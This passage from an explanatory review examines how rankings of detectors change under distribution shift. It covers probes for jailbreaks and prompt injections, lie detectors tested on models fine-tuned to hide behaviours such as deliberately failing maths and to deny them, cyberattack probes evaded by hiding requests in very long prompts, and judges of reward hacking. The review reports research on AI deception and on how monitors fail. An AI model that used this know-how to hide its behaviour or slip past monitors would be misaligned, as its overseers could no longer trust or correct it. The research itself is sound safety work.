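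The nuclear norm had the best average, 0.88. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of the classifier's probabilities, with a row for each input and a column for each class. After scaling, it is highest when the classifier is confident and spreads its answers evenly over the classes. With two classes, a detector that gives every run a 50% chance of cheating scores 0.5, one that is certain every run is honest scores 0.71, and one that confidently flags exactly half of the runs scores 1.

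The nuclear norm is a poor way to choose a cheating detector when cheating is rare. If agents cheat in 2% of runs, a perfect detector scores only 0.80, well below a detector that confidently flags half of the runs. Deng and colleagues also found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others. Even its correlation of 0.77 on the tissue images would mean, for roughly normal data, that about one pair in five was in the wrong order.

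Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, compared their method with source performance as a way to rank six models on detecting pneumonia at a hospital whose X-rays none of the models had trained on. The method sorts the hospital's unlabelled X-rays into groups by a model's predicted probability of pneumonia. For each group, it trains one small classifier with the whole group labelled healthy and another with it labelled ill, then tests both on labelled source X-rays. A large difference between their scores suggests that the group is nearly all one class. This works only if pneumonia looks much the same in the source X-rays and the new ones.

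With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the label-free ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking for each of the three source datasets. With six models, this means that one pair of neighbouring models was swapped, and the two had similar true AUCs. Ranking by source AUC gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so neither method was clearly better.

The label-free method did better when Larrea and colleagues cut the labelled source test set to 50 X-rays. With the largest source dataset, its average correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.61 for source AUC. But the method still used the full labelled training set, about 30,000 X-rays in that case, so the result doesn't show how well it would work for a hospital with only 50 labels. The researchers also adjusted the target set to have the same share of pneumonia cases as the source, which requires target labels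 and removes one of the most likely differences between hospitals.

### Testing for a drop in accuracy

Sometimes a user only wants to know whether a chosen classifier still works. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *Suitability Filter*. They train a logistic regression on labelled source data to predict whether each of the classifier's answers is right, using signals such as its highest class probability. They average these predictions over a source test set and over the user's unlabelled data, then use a non-inferiority test to compare the two averages.

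This test assumes that accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than a chosen margin, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes that two groups are the same. The classifier is declared suitable only if the test rejects the assumed drop. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", so a classifier can't pass just because the sample is small.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, with the margin set to zero. In the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, the filter never marked the classifier as suitable. This is encouraging, but the experiments reuse 46 batches of user images and three trained networks, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent trials.

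The limit on false approvals holds only if the predicted chances of being right are accurate on average for the target data, or if the user adjusts the margin for the error. Suppose the margin, or acceptable drop, is 5 points and the predictions are accurate on the source. If a small labelled sample shows that they overstate target accuracy by 4 points, the user has to reduce the margin to 1 point. The filter's guarantee therefore requires some target labels. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter only for covariate shift.

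A classifier that passes the test may not keep its rank either. If A had 90% accuracy on the source and passes with a 2-point margin, we have evidence that its accuracy is still at least 88%, but B may have risen from 87% to 91% and overtaken it.

Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibrating a classifier, estimating prevalence and predicting accuracy are equivalent problems when there are two classes. A perfect method for any one of them that worked on any subset of the data would solve the other two. For example, the detector from the first section flagged 240 of 1,000 runs. If we knew that it was right on 160 of the flagged runs and 720 of the others, we could add these to get its accuracy, 88%. Adding the 160 to the 40 unflagged runs it got wrong would give the prevalence, 20%. Conversely, a perfect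 prevalence estimate for each group of runs with the same score would give calibrated probabilities.

Accuracy prediction is therefore no easier than the other two problems, and how well methods for all three work depends on the kind of shift. In Moreo's calibration experiments, four methods designed for shifted data clearly beat a standard method fitted only to source data under label shift. Under simulated covariate shift, none of the four had a better average rank than the standard method, although two were designed for that kind of shift.

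### Detecting a change in the inputs

Many monitoring tools test only whether target inputs differ from source inputs. A difference is weak evidence that a ranking has changed. For example, if the company's logging software adopts a new date format, a test could distinguish old runs from new ones perfectly, while detectors that ignore dates would perform as before.

Large samples also make trivial changes statistically significant. If hard inputs rise from 10% to 11% between two samples of 10,000, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but A's lead over B in the earlier example falls only from 1.20 to 1.02 points. Large changes can also leave a ranking unchanged. ImageNot's images were easy to distinguish from ImageNet's, yet the network designs kept their order after retraining.

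A negative result doesn't guarantee that the ranking holds either, because the definition of cheating can change while the inputs stay the same. Input tests are still useful for finding new kinds of input, such as the browser runs. The other estimates are least reliable on these inputs, so this is where to spend money on labels.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Two classifiers can differ in accuracy only because of the inputs on which they disagree, so comparing them may take few labels. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) examined 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 inputs in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*. The pairs disagreed on about 55 inputs on average, and labelling those inputs would settle which classifier was more accurate on the batch.

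Other measures can also need labels on inputs where the classifiers agree. F1, a popular measure when true cases are rare, is twice the number of correctly flagged cases divided by the sum of true cases and flagged cases. In an example from Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, four of ten inputs are true cases. Classifier Q flags three inputs that classifier C doesn't, and one of those is a true case. Both flag another three inputs, and neither flags the last four. C has the higher F1 (0.86 to 0.80) if both classifiers flag the other three true cases, but Q does (0.20 to 0) if neither flags them. Settling the F1 ranking took an average of 121 labels per batch with their most efficient labelling order, or 75 if the user would accept a choice up to 0.01 worse than the best.

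Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, found that labels on the cases where classifiers disagreed were enough to choose between them by accuracy in all 108 comparisons. These labels never settled the choice when the measure also depended on how each classifier ranks its answers by confidence. AUC has the same problem, since two detectors can flag identical runs and still order them differently.

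These labels determine the ranking only on this batch. If 55 disagreements split 33 to 22, the classifier that was right in 33 of them leads by 2.2 percentage points on those 500 inputs, but two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

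## Detectors tested on sources they were not trained on

A developer with labelled data from several sources can simulate the move to a new source by training a detector on all but one of them and testing it on the one left out. Detectors of harmful prompts, lies and faked videos usually do much worse on unfamiliar sources than on new examples from familiar ones, and the detector that does best on familiar sources is often not the best on unfamiliar ones.

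If a detector's scores no longer separate the two classes, discrimination has failed and the developer needs a better detector. If only the threshold or the calibration is off, as in the examples in the first section, adjusting it is enough.

### Holding out a whole dataset

In ordinary cross-validation, a developer pools the labelled data, shuffles them and divides them into, say, five parts. The developer trains on four parts, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. If the data came from 17 datasets, examples from all 17 usually end up on both sides of every split. Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the data by source instead:

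1. Set aside one dataset with all its examples.
2. Train a new detector from scratch on the other 16.
3. Score the examples in the dataset set aside and record the result.
4. Put that dataset back, set aside the next, and continue until each has had a turn.

This produces 17 detectors and 17 results. The developer will probably release an eighteenth detector trained on all the data, and the 17 results suggest how well it might perform on a source nobody has collected yet.

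In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the procedure to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including requests for harmful help, attempts to get around a model's safety training (jailbreaks), and instructions hidden in text that a model reads (prompt injections). These classifiers, called probes, are small and take a language model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Fomin compiled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that shared a system prompt, leaving 17 for the held-out tests.

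| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation doesn't show that the Qwen probes will lose about twice as much performance as the others on sources they were not trained on. Official test sets don't show this either if they come from the same sources as the training data. The Llama probe's AUC was 0.997 on six datasets that have official test sets.

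Leaving a dataset out of training reduced accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Accuracy on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, was 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it included none. On SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

Both discrimination and thresholds failed. Among the datasets with both attacks and harmless prompts, the held-out AUC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in documents. On BIPIA, then, the scores themselves separate the classes poorly. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset. The AUCs in the table pool scores from 17 separately trained probes, so if the probes used different parts of the scale, these AUCs would fall somewhat even if each probe separated its own dataset well.

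Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still be too easy if the datasets resemble one another. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful help, so holding out one leaves similar requests in the training data. When Fomin held out the whole category, accuracy on the two datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out categories is a better test for a company that expects new kinds of attack, not just new examples of known kinds.

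### How a dataset gives away the answer

Suppose one training dataset contains only attacks, all written as emails, and another contains only harmless trivia questions. A classifier can get every prompt right by checking for email formatting. Cross-validation won't expose this, because the test emails come from the same dataset and are attacks too. The classifier would raise constant false alarms on a company's real emails.

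Fomin's collection makes such shortcuts easy to learn. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. Always guessing the more common class in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. The datasets are also easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source from Llama's internal features, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 sources.

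The Enron dataset, which consists of genuine business emails, fits this explanation. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails it was tested on when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when the whole dataset was held out of training.

The availability of a shortcut doesn't prove that the probes depend on it. Of the 50 features with the most influence on one Llama probe, Fomin identified 14 whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. A 12.5-point accuracy gap also remained across five datasets that each contain a real mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, where knowing the source isn't enough to tell whether a prompt is an attack.

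Information that identifies an attack is hard to separate from information that identifies the dataset it came from. When Fomin removed the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset, held-out accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset, fell by 34 on another and fell by 1.75 overall. Fomin tried seven remedies, and the best gained only 0.7 points, leaving most of the gap. Developers can avoid the problem by collecting harmless examples from the same sources, and in the same format, as the attacks.

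### Which detector comes out ahead

Fomin compared three kinds of probe for Llama: logistic regression on the raw activations, logistic regression on features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features), and a small neural network. When whole datasets were held out of training, logistic regression on raw activations had the highest AUC, at 0.912, compared with 0.841 for the neural network and 0.838 for the sparse features.

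The classifier trained on raw activations had the highest accuracy on only 3 of the 17 datasets and tied for first on two more. The neural network was the sole leader on six and the classifier trained on sparse features on four. On emails with hidden instructions, raw activations beat the neural network by 71% to 46%, but on AdvBench the neural network won by 97% to 91%. All these accuracies use a threshold of 0.5, and on a dataset that contains only attacks, a classifier can score higher just by flagging more prompts. This can't explain all of the neural network's wins, because two of its six were on datasets of harmless prompts. The ranking also depends on the language model. On Gemma, sparse features beat raw activations by 76% to 68%.

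Fomin's comparison with LlamaGuard, Meta's detector, largely avoids the threshold problem by setting both detectors to flag 3% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard caught 97% of the harmful requests, which it was trained to detect, and the probe caught 64%. For instructions hidden in documents and emails, LlamaGuard caught 27% and the probe caught 60%. A buyer who tested both detectors only on harmful requests would therefore pick the wrong one for a system that reads documents.

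Keeping a threshold set on earlier data can change how detectors rank, even when their ranking by discrimination stays the same. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set four detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then used the same thresholds on other data. The table compares attacks in that dataset with instructions hidden in documents, which change what a model does but contain nothing harmful.

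| Detector | Attacks missed, original | Attacks missed, hidden | AUC, original | AUC, hidden | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | 31% | 81% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53% | 69% | 0.94 | 0.63 | 15% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 69% | 0.88 | 0.42 | 40% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 84% | 97% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 3% |

The Qwen judge drops from first to third when the detectors are ranked by attacks missed, and ProtectAI ties for first. When they are ranked by AUC, the judge is still well ahead and ProtectAI is last, worse than guessing. The judge's threshold is now far too strict, so it flags almost nothing, and a new threshold would fix much of that. ProtectAI catches as many attacks as it does only because it also flags 40% of harmless documents. No threshold will fix that, because ProtectAI tends to score harmless documents above attacks.

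Biswas's main claim is that when these detectors miss an attack, they give it a probability of being an attack close to zero. This is dangerous for anyone who treats a low score as proof of safety, but it follows largely from the detectors' thresholds. The three released detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack they missed must have scored below 3%.

Biswas also measures calibration error on attacks alone, and finds an error of 0.91 in a case where the error over all inputs is only 0.06. Even a well-calibrated detector does badly on this measure. The cheating detector from the first section would have an error of 0.45, because it correctly gives some cheating runs a low probability. The measure is useful for showing that attacks receive low scores, but low scores on attacks don't by themselves mean that a detector is miscalibrated.

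### Lie detectors and models trained to lie

Researchers usually test lie detectors on models that they have told to lie. The lies people most want to catch would come from a model that had learned to hide something during training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors in both situations:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's written reasoning as well as its answer.
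- The Apollo probe reads activations from the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it just lied, then reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and looks at how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each.

The prompted lies came from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which were asked trivia questions they could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. The trained lies came from 13 models, fine-tuned from two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours, such as deliberately failing mathematics questions asked in English, and to deny these behaviours.

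The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's sensitivity and the share of honest answers it leaves unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

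The judge reached 0.82 on the trained models, down from 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models. To be sure that a trained model was lying and not mistaken, Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which its written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. This selection gave the judge an advantage, because it excluded lies without such reasoning, on which the judge would probably do much worse.

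Did-You-Lie's move from last of the three to first in the table may not be a real reversal. On prompted lies by the two original Qwen models alone, the judge averaged 0.96, the two probes about 0.90 each with Did-You-Lie slightly ahead, and unrelated questions 0.78. The order is the same on the trained models, so this comparison, the closest available, suggests that the ranking held while the scores fell sharply. However, two closely related base models provide little evidence.

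Discrimination fell for all three detectors in the table, but the threshold explains most of the difference in balanced accuracy between the two probes on trained lies. Both had an AUC of 0.75. If the scores in each class are roughly normal with the same spread, a detector with that AUC can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at its best threshold. Did-You-Lie reached 0.65, while Apollo was barely above guessing. The researchers had set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, and Apollo's threshold suited the new material poorly.

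The trained lies differ from the trivia lies in subject as well as in how they were produced, so Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to conceal that it knew the user's gender, one of the hidden behaviours. The Apollo and unrelated-questions detectors still scored at or near chance, so training can't be the main reason they fail on this behaviour. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the trained lies.

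On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable subject models, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between a detector's balanced accuracy and a general index of model capability. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it holds for trained lies, and it means that a detector may catch a different share of each model's lies. The order of the detectors also depends on the subject model. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the judge came last with 0.53 and Apollo scored 0.84. On Kimi K2.6, the judge scored 0.98 and Did-You-Lie came last with 0.73.

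Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known result from the original Apollo study (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), which reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens (words or pieces of words), but the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole-answer scores, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers on the role-playing test. The error affected only the threshold, not the probe's scores.

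### Probes that work only where they were trained

Language models' activations often contain enough information to detect a lie, but it is hard to find a probe that reads it correctly in more than one setting. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets. Nine of these probes had an AUC of at least 0.993 on new examples from their own datasets. A standard probe trained on simple factual statements had an average AUC of 0.689 across the same ten datasets. Its AUC was 0.984 when the model had to convince someone of something false, but 0.374, worse than chance, on one dataset of lies told under pressure.

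Choosing a better all-round probe raised the average only to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers used the test results to pick, so a user would probably get a lower average. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and choosing a probe for it. This advice is sensible for a company with a specific concern, but less useful to one that doesn't know which kind of deception to expect.

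A probe can also separate lies from honest answers on a new source but score them in the wrong direction. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a general collection of lies and tested them on models that falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. At the deeper of two layers, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.13, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained within that dataset reached 0.95. Flipping the first probe's scores would give 0.87, but knowing to flip them requires labels from the new source. At the deeper layer, a different type of transferred probe came first on each of the paper's four datasets.

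The shortcut problem also arises in tests of lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In their first test, every true answer followed the normal system prompt and every false one followed a role-playing prompt. A detector could therefore predict the label from the prompt alone, as it could from the source in Fomin's attack-only datasets. In their second test, true and false answers both followed the role-playing prompt.

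On Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The AUC of a probe trained on pairs of true and false answers to the same prompt hardly changed (0.91 to 0.90), and that probe rose from third to first among nine probes from earlier work. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of these nine probes is only 0.28. A tenth probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid these shortcuts, had an AUC of 0.98 in both tests. They chose its training data with these problems in mind, so a source none of them had seen would be a fairer test.

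An AUC of 0.33 may partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther tells the truth when it says the Earth is round, even though the character believes otherwise. If the Did-You-Lie probe follows the character's beliefs, it is detecting lies under a different definition from the researchers', and a new threshold would not fix that.

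### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and also chose the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes under several changes that occur in real use, including conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks and very long prompts. Performance fell most on the very long prompts. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code.

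| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
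| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The way a probe combines its scores for individual tokens explains much of this. Suppose a probe averages its token scores, and each token of a 200-token harmful request scores 4 while each token of ordinary code scores −2. The request averages 4 on its own. If it is placed inside 900,000 tokens of code, the average for the whole input is about −2, the same as for code with no request in it. An attention probe gives more weight to some tokens than to others, but in this test it still failed to detect the harmful requests.

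Taking the highest score solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Kramár and colleagues got the best compromise by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest average, so one stray token matters less.

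The results look like threshold failures in both directions. Averaging lowers the score of every long prompt, so the probe misses attacks and almost never raises a false alarm. Taking the highest score raises every score. But Kramár and colleagues report error rates at only one threshold and no AUC for long prompts, so the scores may also have stopped separating the classes. A separate threshold for long prompts would work for the simple averaging probe only if the tiny difference an attack makes to the average could still be detected.

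The five attention probes and judges performed almost identically on short attacks, missing between 8.4% and 10.0% of them. On long attacks they missed between 0% and 88%, and their scores on short attacks did not predict which one would fail.

Training on long prompts also worked, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. Other distribution shifts remained difficult. The selected ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash.

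No classifier was best on every test, so the overall ranking depends on how much each error counts. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. With those weights, the attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had an overall error of 3.5%, slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 3.7%. A team worried mainly about long attacks would rank that probe lower. The order of the best new probes was close to random. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat its closest rival, which an automated search had designed, 51% of the time.

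### Deepfakes outside the benchmark

Deepfake detectors, which look for video, audio or images faked with AI, changed rank when Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge tested them on hidden videos. More than 2,000 people entered the competition, which scored their detectors first on a public test set and then on the hidden videos, which included clips from the internet. According to Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best detector on the public set was 82.56% accurate. Selim Seferbekov's detector won on the hidden videos with 65.18% accuracy, after ranking fourth on the public set. The next four on the hidden videos had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public set.

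Distribution shift is only one reason the ranking changed. Entrants could see their public scores and tune their detectors to them, and with so many entries, luck probably helped the public leader. The competition also ranked entries by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a detector could lose places through bad calibration even if it separated real and fake videos as well as before. We therefore can't tell from the final places how much of the reshuffling came from changes in how well detectors separated the two.

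*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that discrimination fails. The researchers collected video, audio and images that people had shared on social media or submitted to a detection service during 2024. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. If an AUC near 1 falls by half, it is about 0.5, which is no better than chance, and choosing a new threshold would not help. Commercial detectors and open-source detectors retrained on some of the new material did better, but still did worse than human forensic analysts.

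## When a detector ranks models and its errors differ between them

A detector's error rates depend on where its inputs come from, and each AI model is a different source, with its own writing style and kinds of mistakes. A ranking of models by flagged rate therefore reflects both how the models behave and how accurate the detector is on each one. Simple algebra separates these two effects and shows how much detector error would put two models in the wrong order.

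### From true rates to flagged rates

Let π be the prevalence of cheating in a model's runs, s the detector's sensitivity on those runs and f its false-positive rate. The flagged rate q adds up the cheating that the detector catches and the honest runs that it flags by mistake:

q = πs + (1 − π)f

For the detector in the first section, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 gives the flagged rate of 24%. The formula can also be written as q = f + π(s − f). If s and f are the same for models A and B, f cancels when we subtract one flagged rate from the other:

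q_A − q_B = (π_A − π_B)(s − f)

Even a poor detector keeps the true order, as long as s is greater than f. Suppose A cheats in 30% of its runs and B in 20%, and the detector flags 30% of cheating runs and 20% of honest ones from either model. It then flags 23% of A's runs and 22% of B's, which is the right order, but the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 1. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 14,000 runs per model, compared with about 150 for a perfect detector.

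With enough runs, the detector can reverse the order of two models only if it has differential error, meaning that s or f differs between them. Suppose A cheats in 4% of its runs and B in 2%, and the detector catches 80% of the cheating by either. Because s is the same for both, only a difference in f can reverse their order.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of cheating | 4% | 2% |
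| Flagged rate if f is 1% for both | 4.16% | 2.58% |
| Flagged rate if f is 1% for A and 3% for B | 4.16% | 4.54% |

In the last row B looks worse, though neither model has changed its behaviour. The order flips once the detector's false-positive rate on B passes 2.6%. Sensitivity would have to differ far more between the models to flip the order. With f at 1% for both, the detector's sensitivity on A would have to fall from 80% to about 40%.

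This formula splits the gap into its parts:

q_A − q_B = (π_A − π_B)(s_B − f_B) + π_A(s_A − s_B) + (1 − π_A)(f_A − f_B)

In the last row of the table, the parts are 1.54, 0 and −1.92 points, which add up to −0.38. A difference in sensitivity is weighted by how often A cheats, and a difference in false-positive rate by how often A is honest. False alarms are therefore the main threat to the ranking when models rarely cheat, and missed cheating is the main threat when they cheat most of the time.

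### Correcting the flagged rate

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, solved the flagged-rate formula for the prevalence:

estimated π = (q − f) / (s − f)

*How much malware is out there, anyway?*, a post by the security company Sophos, works through an example in which 2,029 of 35,000 people, or 5.8%, test positive for an infection. The test detects 95% of infections and has a false-positive rate of 3%, so the estimated infection rate is (5.8 − 3)/(95 − 3), or about 3.0%. Slightly more than half of the positive results are false.

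Machine-learning researchers call the same correction "adjusted classify and count". Moreo explains that it takes s and f from labelled source data and assumes label shift, under which both stay the same. A new subject model usually breaks that assumption because its honest runs look different from those in the source data.

With the correct error rates for model B, the estimate is (4.54 − 3)/(80 − 3), or 2%. If the tester instead uses the 1% false-positive rate measured on the source, the estimates are 4.5% for B and 4.0% for A, so the order is still wrong. Correcting every model with the same s and f cannot change the ranking given by the raw flagged rates, because it shifts and scales them all in the same way.

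If the actual error rates exceed the assumed ones by Δs and Δf, the estimate is too high by

[πΔs + (1 − π)Δf] / (s − f)

For a model that cheats in 2% of its runs, an error of one percentage point in f moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, while an error of ten points in s moves it by only about 0.25 points.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. Even if we know s and f exactly, the variance of the estimate from n runs is q(1 − q)/[n(s − f)²]. Here is the standard error for a model that cheats in 4% of its runs, with 1,000 runs and a false-positive rate of 1%.

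| Sensitivity | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points |
| 5% | 8.5 points |

When s equals f, the flagged rate does not depend on the prevalence, so no correction can recover the prevalence. The corrected estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate is below the assumed f.

In practice s and f are themselves estimates. If a tester measures them on n₁ runs with known cheating and n₀ runs known to be honest, the variance becomes approximately

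[q(1 − q)/n + π²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Suppose the tester has 1,000 runs from each model and measures the detector's error rates for each model on another 100 cheating runs and 300 honest ones. B's corrected rate then has a standard error of about 1.5 points and A's about 1.1. The corrected rates would be in the right order on average, but the 2-point gap between them has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the tester still couldn't tell which model cheats more. About two thirds of the variance in B's corrected rate comes from uncertainty about f and less than 1% from uncertainty about s. When cheating is rare, labeling more honest runs reduces the standard error much more than adding examples of cheating.

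Sophos had the same problem with real malware. It estimated its detector's error rates from customer files for which it also had labels, and included the uncertainty in those rates when it estimated the share of customers' files that were malware. For one week in May 2020, the 95% interval for that share was 0.06% to 0.6%.

Mistakes in the reference labels cause a further bias. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a dataset of agents' runs called *MALT* (2025), which includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign without reading each one. Based on a smaller set that people did read, METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If all the mislabelled runs contain the behaviour a detector is meant to find, a perfect detector would flag about 6% of the "benign" runs and appear to have a 6% false-positive rate. Subtracting that from B's flagged rate of 4.54% would give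 a negative estimate. For models that rarely cheat, the reference labels must be considerably more accurate than this.

### Why a detector errs more on some models

AI judges may be lenient towards their own outputs, or those of related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this for judges marking answers, as the first section described. Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared AI judges' preferences with people's in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But the judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish whether judges favour themselves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better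 a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text.

These studies measured which answers a judge prefers or marks as correct. The bias may not be equally large when the judge looks for cheating by a related model, but it wouldn't have to be very large to reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge never flags an honest run but catches 80% of an unrelated model's cheating and 60% of a related model's. If the unrelated model cheats in 32% of its runs and the related model in 40%, the judge flags 25.6% of the unrelated model's runs and only 24% of the related model's.

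*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a test from June 2025, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade models from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the judge's own developer. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's o3 did worst by far, followed by o1-preview, while Claude 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7. This order may well be correct, since a bias toward Anthropic's models would not obviously explain why Claude 3.7 ranked below the other two Claude models. Grading the same runs with a judge from another company would show whether the gap between the companies depends on the judge.

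Style and length can mislead a judge too, though how much depends heavily on the judge. Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained lists with reworded copies of the same items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) told a single model to be either brief or wordy. Its win rate against a fixed set of answers went from 23% to 64%, so a reader of the raw win rates could have mistaken it for two very different models. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%.

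Longer runs also give a cheating detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a judge reads a run step by step and wrongly objects to one honest step in 5,000. An honest run of 50 steps then has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 150 steps has a 3% chance. If model A finishes its tasks in 50 steps and model B takes 150, these are the false-positive rates that reversed the models' ranking in the example above. A judge can also miss more in longer runs. The judges of web agents in the first section missed most of the true successes among the longest runs.

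A model's capability can also make detection easier or harder. Lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. If the same is true of cheating, the more capable model will look worse than it is.

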